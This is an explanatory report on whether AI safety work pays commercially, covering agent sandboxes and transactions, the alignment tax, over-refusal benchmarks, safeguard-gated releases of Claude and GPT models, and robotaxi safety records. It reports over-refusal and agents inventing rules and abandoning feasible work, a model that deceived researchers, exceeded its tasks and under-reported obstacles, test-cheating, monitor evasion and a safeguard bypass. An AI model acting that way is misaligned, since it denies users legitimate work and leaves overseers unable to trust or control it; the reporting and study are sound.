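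Keeping the development database separate from the live one protects a user even when the agent ignores an instruction. If an agent ruins an online shop's development database, the shop can keep selling without losing any orders, whereas restoring the live database from a noon copy would lose the orders placed after noon.

The separation could also let a developer leave the agent alone for longer, since a mistake during development no longer reaches customers' records. But the developer then has to move finished changes into the live application and check that they work there. Replit doesn't appear to have published figures on whether its users finished sooner after the change.

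### What a transaction can't take back

Atomix protects only actions that pass through it. If an agent can also run a program that sends email directly, Atomix can't hold the message. Cordon either blocks tools it can't supervise or logs that they acted outside its control. Blocking a tool may stop the job, while a log helps someone investigate the damage but doesn't undo it.

A developer must also describe each tool correctly. In Atomix, this takes about 17 lines of code per tool, which adds up for a company that uses hundreds. Mistakes can remove the protection without anyone noticing. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately misclassified the email tool, 300 of the 500 emails that should have stayed in the queue went out.

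Two irreversible actions in one task create another problem. Suppose an agent has to pay a deposit to a hotel and another to an airline. Atomix can hold both payments until everything else has succeeded, but must then send them one after the other. If the hotel accepts its payment and the airline's system fails, the traveller has paid for the hotel but not the flight. Atomix retries the second payment and then reports which payments went through. It could guarantee that either both went through or neither did only if the hotel and the airline supported a shared procedure for confirming payments, which most outside services don't.

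A transaction can also complete the wrong task. If the agent books flights to the wrong city, every reservation may succeed and Atomix will send the confirmation. In a test with 22 invalid requests, Atomix carried out all of them, but it carried out none when a separate check of what the agent was about to do was added. Someone has to write such a check for each kind of job, or a person has to read the plan before Atomix makes it final, and that review brings back some of the waiting the transaction was meant to remove.

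An agent can't always wait until the end of a task to act. If it negotiates a price by email, it must send its first offer before it can read the reply, so holding every message until the task is complete would prevent it from finishing. The developer can make each message a separate transaction, which lets the agent continue. But if the deal falls through at the fourth email, the supplier will already have received the first three offers.

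## Does training a model to be safe make it more useful?

Isolation and undo limit the damage an agent can do but leave the model unchanged. Developers also train models to behave safely, for example to refuse to explain how to make nerve gas. If this training makes a model better at ordinary work, the alignment tax is negative, and even a company that cared nothing about safety would have a reason to train its models this way.

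### The case for a negative tax

In 2024, a group of alignment researchers argued that their field should look for methods with a negative alignment tax, meaning methods that make models more capable as well as safer. They thought the commercial pressure for more capable AI was too strong to stop. Under that pressure, companies will tend to avoid safety methods that make their models less capable, and they have no commercial reason to adopt methods that leave capability unchanged. But if a safety method clearly improves capability, even careless companies have to adopt it to keep up.

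Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is an example of safety research that also made models more useful. People compare a model's answers to the same request, and a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer. The developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Alignment researchers helped develop RLHF as a way to make AI follow human intentions. The leading AI companies all adopted it, mainly because it made their models much better at doing what customers asked.

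A related argument concerns "alignment windfalls", investments that a company expects both to help align very powerful AI and to increase its profits within three to 12 months. Start-ups look for whatever makes money soon, the argument goes, but can choose only among the methods they know. Anyone who discovers and publicises a windfall can therefore change what companies build without asking them to sacrifice anything. RLHF is again an example. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, estimated that it made up 5 to 20 per cent of the total cost of an early model, which the company could easily recover by selling a better product.

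The most detailed example is Elicit, an AI research assistant. It splits a question about the scientific literature into small steps, modelled on a systematic review, so that people can follow how it reached an answer. Its users stake their reputations on the results, so Elicit's makers say that making the system trustworthy is the same task as making the product valuable. This is plausible, but they have a product to sell, and they don't compare Elicit with a tool that answers the whole question at once.

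### What InstructGPT showed

The best-known early evidence comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI made in 2022 by training GPT-3 with human feedback. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The original often continued a request as if it were a passage of text instead of carrying it out, and fixing this helped customers more than making the model over a hundred times larger.

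InstructGPT's scores also fell on some standard tests, including translation and reading comprehension. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later study that found RLHF reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging the model's parameters from before and after training was the best remedy in that study, though a slight loss remained. A model can score lower on these tests and still be more useful, because a customer may gain far more from a model that follows instructions than from one that translates slightly better.

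### Helpful or harmless?

Critics of the negative-tax argument replied that training a model to be helpful is different from training it to be harmless. RLHF usually does both, because people tend to prefer answers that are useful and inoffensive. The critics expected a model trained on ratings of usefulness alone to be at least as capable. If so, the gain would come from the helpfulness training, and the harmlessness training could still make the model less useful. OpenAI told the people who ranked answers for InstructGPT's training to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so InstructGPT's popularity is weak evidence about training that puts harmlessness first.

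One critic said that with a real alignment tax, an untrained model would sometimes write professional code with a hidden back door, while the trained model would reliably write amateurish code without one. But the untrained versions of GPT models mostly ignored instructions, which made them neither useful nor aligned, so training could easily improve usefulness and alignment together.

The proponents conceded that it may be too simple to say that a whole technique has a negative tax, when a small change in how a company uses it could produce a misaligned model. But they distinguished methods that happen to improve both safety and usefulness from methods invented for safety that prove so useful that no competitor can do without them. They expected researchers to find better examples of the second kind than RLHF.

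This reply defends a possibility, and their other main example was shaky. They said OpenAI's o1 model became both safer and more capable because of a method that rewards each step of a model's reasoning, not only its final answer. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI's public documents neither confirmed nor denied that o1's training used this method.

Another objection was that safety training would still have a cost, even if it made the model better, if the company could have improved the model more by spending the same amount on something else. The proponents answered that some alignment methods might be the cheapest way to improve certain abilities, but neither side gave figures.

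### Reasoning lost after safety training

Recent experiments separate the two kinds of training more clearly, because they start with a capable model and then teach it to refuse harmful requests. Many use reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model called s1.1-32B for five rounds on 1,000 harmful requests. One version used DirectRefusal examples, which contained a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, and the other used examples from the SafeChain dataset, which contained long chains of reasoning.

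| Model | Average score on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to 1,000 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before it was trained to reason. SafeChain lowered the model's reasoning score by only seven points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful requests. Huang and colleagues found no gain in reasoning from SafeChain, although the SafeChain paper had reported that it could improve reasoning on some tests. On another model, LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered the score on a test of graduate-level science from 49.5 to 41.4 per cent and did not reduce harmful answers.

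It isn't clear how much of the loss comes from teaching safety, because a model trained on the same short thought a thousand times may learn to think less. Testing this would require a comparison model trained on equally short and repetitive answers to harmless questions.

Other results suggest that the style of the safety examples matters a great deal. SafeChain's examples came from a DeepSeek model, and when Huang and colleagues used them to train a related DeepSeek model, its score on the science test fell by only one point. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests this idea by rewriting safety examples to resemble the target model's own writing. Compared with the original examples, the rewritten ones improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2 per cent for DirectRefusal and 21.2 per cent for another dataset. The model lost more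 reasoning ability when the examples were less like its own writing. These gains are measured against a model already damaged by ordinary safety training, so they show that developers can avoid much of the tax, but not that safety training makes a model reason better than it did before.

### A method meant to remove the tax

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, try to prevent the loss during training. Training consists of many small adjustments to a model's parameters. At each step, their method calculates a direction of adjustment that would improve safety, s, and another that would improve reasoning, r. If the two partly oppose each other, so that the product s·r is negative, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety adjustment:

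s′ = s − (s·r / |r|²) r

Suppose r is (1, 0) and s is (−0.6, 0.8). Then s·r is −0.6, and the corrected adjustment s′ is (0, 0.8). This smaller step still improves safety but no longer makes reasoning worse. The protection is approximate because it assumes small steps, and it covers only the kinds of reasoning in the training examples.

In a model with 7 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average over five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. Smaller and larger versions of the model gained slightly on the same five tests. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points on a test of general knowledge. Sun and colleagues say that their method effectively eliminates the safety tax, but the 7-billion-parameter model's score on one of the two programming tests fell from 39.8 to 33.7, a drop that customers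 who use it to write code might notice.

A larger drawback of the method was that the model refused more harmless requests that sound dangerous. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7 per cent of them before safety training and 47.7 per cent afterwards. With extra training to reduce such refusals, it refused 22.3 per cent. Judging by the safety scores, Sun and colleagues' main reasoning results come from the version without this extra training. If so, those results don't show that a single model can keep its reasoning ability and also refuse only 22.3 per cent of these requests.

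### How often current models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, can make a model less useful even if its reasoning is intact, because users with legitimate questions get no answer. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent six commercial models thousands of requests that other researchers had labelled harmless. The table shows the share each model refused in August 2026 on an older test, XSTest, and two harder ones.

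| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, including blocked requests | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

The two harder tests use requests chosen because they are likely to trigger a mistaken refusal, so an ordinary customer would see far fewer mistaken refusals than the tests produce. The tests are more useful for comparing models. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro each refused 97.4 per cent of the requests in a separate harmful set, but GPT-5 mini refused about ten percentage points more of the harmless requests in FalseReject than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. A developer can therefore reduce over-refusal to some extent without making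 the model answer more harmful requests.

The second row for Opus 5 includes requests blocked by a classifier, a separate program that screens users' messages. Anthropic said that Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Jordan's figures broadly support this for the model's own replies, but about half of the refusals that users would have seen came from the classifier. Such filters don't result from the model's training, and developers can adjust them separately. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks with Claude Fable 5.2 than with the previous version and said that protection was just as strong.

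Specialists can face much higher refusal rates. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in matched groups of three that differed mainly in whether the protein was harmless, from a dangerous disease or something like a toxin. The models' overall refusal rates ranged from less than 1 to about 95 per cent. Applied Scientific Intelligence, which created the benchmark, reports on its public leaderboard that Grok 4.20 refused 3 per cent of the harmless requests and 82 per cent of the riskiest, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33 and 100 per cent.

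A biologist who works only with harmless proteins would find Grok more useful. Refusing every request in the riskiest group isn't necessarily right, since those requests also described legitimate research. But we can learn little from the comparison about how the companies trained their models. Nearly all of the Claude models' refusals came with the same reason, which led Weidener and colleagues to suspect that Anthropic's access system caused them, more than the models themselves.

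Over-refusal can also be a bigger problem for an agent than for a chatbot. A chatbot user can rephrase a question that was mistakenly refused, but in an automated research job, a refusal at any step may stop all the later ones. If a job needs 40 responses and each has a 1 per cent chance of a mistaken refusal, about a third of jobs will have at least one, assuming the refusals are independent.

An overcautious agent can also stop working without refusing a request. In November 2026, after users complained about unfinished tasks, an Anthropic spokesman said that Claude sometimes invents rules during long jobs and follows them so strictly that it won't take available actions. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 stopped before running an experiment in 63 per cent of moderately difficult sessions on open-ended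 research tasks. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work undone in 6 to 13 per cent of sessions, compared with 4 per cent for Fable 5.1. Nobody has shown that safety training caused this, and changing the agent's instructions reduced the problem.

Anthropic's tests show how hard it is to make a model both refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. On coding requests related to computer security, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, without the safeguards Anthropic adds for customers, the model helped with legitimate and ambiguous security tasks more often than any other model tested, but refused malicious ones least often. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests, but gave undesirable answers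 to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

### Which safety training pays for itself

Training a model to understand and follow instructions improves the product so much that companies would do it even if they had no interest in safety. It also prevents some accidents, since an agent that understands a request to leave a database alone is less likely to delete it. This training is the strongest case for a negative alignment tax, where making a model safer also makes it more useful. But it does little to stop the model from helping someone who asks for something harmful.

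Training a model to refuse dangerous requests usually makes it less useful. Crude methods can halve its score on reasoning tests. Better methods bring the average loss close to zero, but it has been harder to prevent the model from refusing harmless requests too. Those refusals may make the product unusable for a biologist or a security researcher, though customers whose work never resembles anything dangerous may hardly notice them.

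For several other methods, there is too little evidence to tell whether they make a model more useful. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds artificial text about AI to the material a model first learns from, so that the model is better disposed before any later safety training. The paper reports improved alignment with only a marginal effect on general abilities. It claims that minor changes could remove that effect, but has not shown this. Rewarding each step of a model's reasoning could plausibly make a product both safer and better, as could splitting work into steps that people can check, as Elicit does, but the case for both methods rests mainly on argument.

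*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers test AI models, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other. The most informative test would start with a single model and train one copy to be helpful and another to be both helpful and harmless. People would do the same ordinary jobs with each copy, and researchers would measure the time lost to refusals and mistakes. Anthropic already makes "helpful-only" models with reduced safety training to find out how dangerous its systems could be, so it could also use them to measure how harmlessness training affects its customers' work.

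## Can safeguards get a product to market that would otherwise be kept off it?

A developer may accept safeguards that make a model less useful, such as refusals and filters, if it could not sell the model without them. All revenue from the model then depends on these safeguards, including revenue from customers who never ask about anything dangerous.

Suppose that a new model would earn its developer $100 million a month. Safeguards cost $10 million a month to run and drive away customers worth another $5 million, which leaves $85 million. If the developer or a regulator would have kept the unguarded model off the market, the safeguards are worth $85 million a month. If the developer would have released it anyway, they lose $15 million. When the chance that the unguarded model would have stayed off the market is q, the average monthly gain in millions of dollars is

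100q − 15

so the safeguards pay for themselves if q is above 15 per cent. This assumes that the developer has nothing else to sell. If an older model would bring in $80 million a month from the same customers, keeping the new one back costs only $20 million. The gain falls to 20q − 15, and q must be above 75 per cent.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company would have released a model without its safeguards, because the company doesn't have to show this. The evidence is better when a company or government has actually held a model back.

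### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

In April 2026, Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The company considered it too dangerous for the general public and offered it only through its Project Glasswing programme, to organisations that defend important software or infrastructure. According to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), the programme had grown to about 200 organisations by early June.

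Anthropic chose its customers carefully because it did not yet trust its filters. In April, it said it hoped to offer models of this kind to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough to prevent misuse. On 9 June, it announced that the safeguards were now robust enough and began selling one new model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, which anybody could use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted and went to the Glasswing organisations.

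Fable's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, the screening programs described earlier. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch. The same happens when someone seems to be collecting Fable's answers to train a competing model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the riskiest requests.

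In early data, the switch happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Anthropic said Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos in the rest. This is good for the seller, which can charge everyone for its best model while withholding a small part of what it can do.

The trade-off was much worse for biologists. At first, Fable passed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had wanted to release the model as soon as possible, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Business customers also had to let Anthropic keep their conversations for 30 days so it could look for attacks spread over many requests. Some companies cannot accept that condition, even if their work is harmless.

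Anthropic has since relaxed some of these limits. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update on 7 August reduced switches on biology questions by about 85 per cent. R&D World notes that this figure is relative and that Anthropic published no absolute error rate. In September, the company replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, whose cybersecurity filters produced 60 per cent fewer false alarms. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of that drop to a rule change that let users look for weaknesses in software, but not write programs to exploit them. Eligible business customers no longer had to leave their data with Anthropic.

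MacRumors (2026) reports that Anthropic limited the unrestricted model, Mythos 5.1, to American companies and individuals in its trusted access programmes. Anthropic says the model also powers Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests repairs for a person to review. Anthropic can therefore sell the model's security skills to all large business customers without giving them direct access to the model.

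### Nineteen days off the market

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government imposed export controls on it and Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. A better identity check would have let Anthropic keep selling them to Americans.

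According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came about because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software weaknesses. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the weakness. Anthropic responded by training a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after its suspension.

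The government had taken Fable off the market and let it return after Anthropic added a classifier. No other case from 2026 is as close an example of a safeguard getting a blocked product to market. But the classifier was only part of the settlement. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them and computing power for joint research. And on 26 June, before it cleared Fable, the government had let a group of American organisations return to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Knowing who the customers were apparently mattered to the government at least as much as the classifier did.

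The new classifier also probably did little to make anyone safer. When Anthropic repeated the Amazon test on other models, all of them could produce the same demonstration, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the bypass was harmless, but if its tests are right, the classifier was a safeguard against something attackers could already get from other models. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming, so customers were inconvenienced by a safeguard whose main benefit was permission to sell the model.

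A government can also shut a company out because of its safeguards. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to lift its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "material revenue losses". It also warned that restrictions like those of June could return and damage its reputation.

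### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI set its conditions for release before it had a model that met them. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level of cyberattack skill if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework calls for OpenAI to stop developing such a model further until the company has specified adequate safeguards (Help Net Security, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*, 2026).

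GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the protections. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more firmly. In tests that try to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky, and added monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop an unauthorised action. OpenAI concluded that these measures reduced the risk enough to release the model.

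Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model first to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme, on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow within days. The public version reviews code for weaknesses and repairs them, but according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, it won't write a program to demonstrate an attack. OpenAI plans to relax some limits for trusted users through Daybreak so they can confirm suspected weaknesses and analyse malicious software.

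| Version | Who could use it | Security and biology work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | About 200 chosen organisations by June | Finding and exploiting weaknesses, for defence |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | Anyone | Finds weaknesses but won't write exploits; limits on advanced biology |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Vetted American companies and individuals | Fewer limits in the customer's approved field |
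| GPT-6 Astra, September | Paying customers and developers | Reviews and repairs code; refuses advanced attack work |
| GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak access | A few testers, then approved defenders | Wider defensive work |

OpenAI warned that legitimate users would notice the safeguards, including some whose work has no direct connection with security. A monitor may pause a long job and ask the user to review an action, which brings back the approval prompt that isolation is meant to remove. When developers connect to Astra from their own programs, the job stops instead of pausing. OpenAI didn't say how often this happens. Its *Safety overview* (2026) also says that the company runs the monitors whenever customers let Astra use tools, at "significant compute cost".

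The evidence that the protections work is mixed. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra very hard hacking exercises and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat in 56 per cent of tests and Astra never did. But six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra also rests partly on monitors, which Astra could sometimes evade when testers told it to. Astra was also less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning.

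Once a company has built such protections, it can reuse them. In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which also reached the Critical level and kept the safeguards made for Astra. OpenAI says Terra performs about as well as Astra on one test of professional work, at a tenth of the price per unit of text. OpenAI had already paid to develop most of the protections, so reusing them could help it sell a product for routine jobs such as copying invoices into accounting software.

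### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to follow Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the plan in late September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI's own explanation was milder. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not good enough at staying within its authority or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

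A filter probably couldn't have got this product to market. Anthropic could withhold Fable's answers on hacking and biology because few customers need them. A model that exceeds its authority might do so while preparing a budget or tidying a folder, so there is no small group of topics to block. Vetting customers wouldn't help much either, because the model can do this even when the user has no bad intentions. OpenAI had monitors that could stop some of these actions, but it said when it introduced them that they could not replace a well-behaved model.

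Customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, so the decision cost OpenAI only whatever extra the new version would have earned, as in the second calculation above. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

GPT-6.2 shows how a company can restrict one use of a model in order to sell it for others. In a test on recently disclosed flaws in Google's Chrome browser and its V8 engine, the model managed to run code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore tightened its default limits on cybersecurity help. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. For other work, developers who use the new Astra through the API got what OpenAI calls its most capable model for complex professional projects,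 at a price 20 per cent below that of GPT-6 Astra.

The new models also more often left out obstacles they had met when they reported on their work. This resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The company says it is investigating. It may well have found the fault milder this time, but outsiders can't compare the two cases, so they can't tell how bad a model must be before OpenAI holds it back.

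### Looking for the effect on revenue

Fable 5 was on sale for only three days of the second quarter of 2026 and for all of the third. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives Anthropic's revenue as $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $16.96 billion in the third, a rise of 47 per cent. The safeguards that let Anthropic sell Fable to everybody may account for some of that rise, but these totals don't show whether they do.

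But Anthropic had been growing even faster before. thezvi lists Fable's data retention rules among the reasons for the disappointing third quarter, along with unpopular versions of the company's Opus models, strong competition from Astra and a possible seasonal dip. The safeguards may have made Fable's sales possible while also driving some customers away. Neither company appears to publish revenue by model, and each changed its prices and capabilities at the same time as its safeguards, so total revenue isn't enough to separate these effects.

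Anthropic could use its own records to estimate how much business it loses to false alarms. The update of 7 August made Fable much more useful to people with questions about biology and changed little for programmers. If spending by biologists then rose faster than spending by programmers, the difference would indicate how much revenue the stricter filter had been costing the company. Anthropic behaves as if this loss matters. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) suggests that Fable 5.1, with its looser filters and new privacy options, could become the pattern for future releases, in which a more intelligent model is no longer enough.

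### The pledge Anthropic dropped

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training or delay a release if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In the calculation above, this was a promise that q would be high. It gave the company's researchers a commercial argument for their work, because without adequate safeguards there would be no new product.

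Anthropic dropped that pledge in a new version of the policy in February 2026. It would no longer commit to pausing on its own if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

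Critics replied that such a promise matters most when competitors are close, which is when the new policy releases the company from it. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, warned that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Anthropic's argument is reasonable if a pause would hand the market to someone worse, but every company in the race can make the same argument by pointing to the others.

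Two months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public anyway. So a company can hold a model back without having promised to, perhaps because it fears the harm, or the lawsuits and regulation that might follow. According to NDTV Profit's summary of Anthropic's prospectus, the company regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. Safety researchers have a weaker argument for their budget when release depends on a judgement call rather than a rule, because the managers who decide on the budget can also decide to release the model without the safeguard.

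### Robotaxis need someone else's permission

Companies that run driverless taxis don't always decide for themselves whether to go to market. In California, a company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run cars without a driver and another from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. If a good safety record can win permission, there should be evidence of it in California's permit decisions.

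On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. Waymo belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and General Motors controlled Cruise. Both companies claimed to be safer than human drivers. Cruise said that in its first million driverless miles it had 65 per cent fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers in the same city. Researchers at the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech had worked out the human drivers' collision rate with General Motors.

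On 2 October, a car with a human driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The DMV also said Cruise had at first failed to disclose the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. Cruise then stopped driverless rides nationwide. It later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the business.

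Cruise thus lost its permit despite a low average crash rate. Regulators were weighing one alarming accident and doubted that the company was telling them everything. The 65 per cent figure also mostly reflected minor collisions, because a million miles is too short a distance to show much about the kind of severe failure that ended the service.

### How good is Waymo's record?

The most detailed published comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers comes from the company's own researchers. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compared 56.7 million miles that the cars drove without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with human driving in the same areas. They excluded motorways and adjusted for injuries not reported to the police. Waymo's cars had two crashes with a suspected serious injury, where human drivers would have had about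 13, a reduction of 85 per cent. With such small numbers the percentage is uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

A study with the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims and reached a similar result. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to nine property damage claims and two injury claims, compared with an expected 78 and 26 for human drivers. Waymo employees helped write this paper too, but the human rates came from Swiss Re's records of more than 500,000 claims. Neither study covers enough miles to compare deaths, since American drivers travel roughly 80 million miles per road death.

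Tesla's published figures are much harder to interpret. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.4 million miles for drivers using its driver-assistance system, compared with about one per 0.7 million for American drivers in general. But a person was supervising every Tesla, much of the driving was on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile, and Tesla's cars are newer than average. The comparison is therefore almost no evidence of how safely a Tesla would drive itself through a city.

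| | Waymo | Cruise | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published comparison | 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas | 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco | One crash per 6.4 million supervised miles, against 0.7 million nationally |
| Who calculated it | Waymo, in a peer-reviewed journal | Cruise, with a human rate from two universities and General Motors | Tesla |
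| Fleet | About 2,500 (November 2025) | 950 (November 2023) | A few dozen robotaxis in Austin (late 2025) |
| Rides | More than 14 million in 2025 | None without a driver after October 2023 | No comparable figure |
| California permits | Paid driverless rides | Suspended in October 2023 | Human driver required at the end of 2025 |

A company can get to market without a safety record where the law doesn't require one. Tesla began its taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat to watch the car. By the autumn these taxis had driven about a quarter of a million miles. At the human rate in Waymo's study, they would have had about 0.06 serious-injury crashes in that distance, so having none would not show that they were safer than human drivers. Tesla could still launch because Texas required no state permit for such a service at the time. In California, where it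 would have had to apply for one, it was still using human drivers at the end of the year.

### Did the record win permission and riders?

Waymo's safety record can't explain its first permissions, because Waymo built that record on roads where it was already allowed to drive. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, years before it had enough miles for the studies above. Arizona, like Texas, required little in advance.

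Money and an early start clearly helped. Google began work on self-driving cars in 2009, and Waymo raised more than $11 billion between 2020 and 2024. A start-up would probably have run out of money long before its cars had driven 50 million miles. But Cruise had billions too, and it won permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, more than a year before Waymo did. The two companies had similar resources and received the same permit on the same day. Their outcomes then differed because of how their cars behaved and how far regulators trusted them.

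A good safety record seems to matter more for keeping permission to operate than for getting it. In 2025, Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin about 20 times. Federal regulators opened an investigation and the company recalled its software, but it kept carrying passengers. Nobody was hurt in those incidents, so regulators might have been as patient with any company. Still, Waymo could show them evidence from tens of millions of miles of driving, which Cruise could not do after a single terrible accident.

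Riders seem to like Waymo's robotaxis. Obi, an app that compares fares, analysed almost 90,000 ride offers in San Francisco in the spring of 2025. A Waymo cost $20.43 on average, an Uber $15.58 and a Lyft $14.44, yet Waymo was still winning customers. Some riders may be paying for safety, while others may be curious or want a quiet car without a stranger in it. They also couldn't choose between a safer and a less safe robotaxi, because Cruise had left the city and Tesla's cars there still had drivers.

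## Do customers choose the safer AI product?

Buyers of AI models and agents can compare several products, unlike San Francisco's robotaxi riders. Anthropic has long bet that these buyers will prefer a careful supplier. In TIME's 2024 profile *Inside Anthropic*, Dario Amodei argued that the way his company competes could start a "race to the top" on safety.

By late 2025 he was making the commercial case more directly. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) quotes him as saying that "businesses value trust and reliability" and that he had found "synergies" between safety work and models that appeal to businesses. Two months later, according to Fortune (2026), he told an interviewer that Anthropic was under great commercial pressure and that its safety work made this "even harder".

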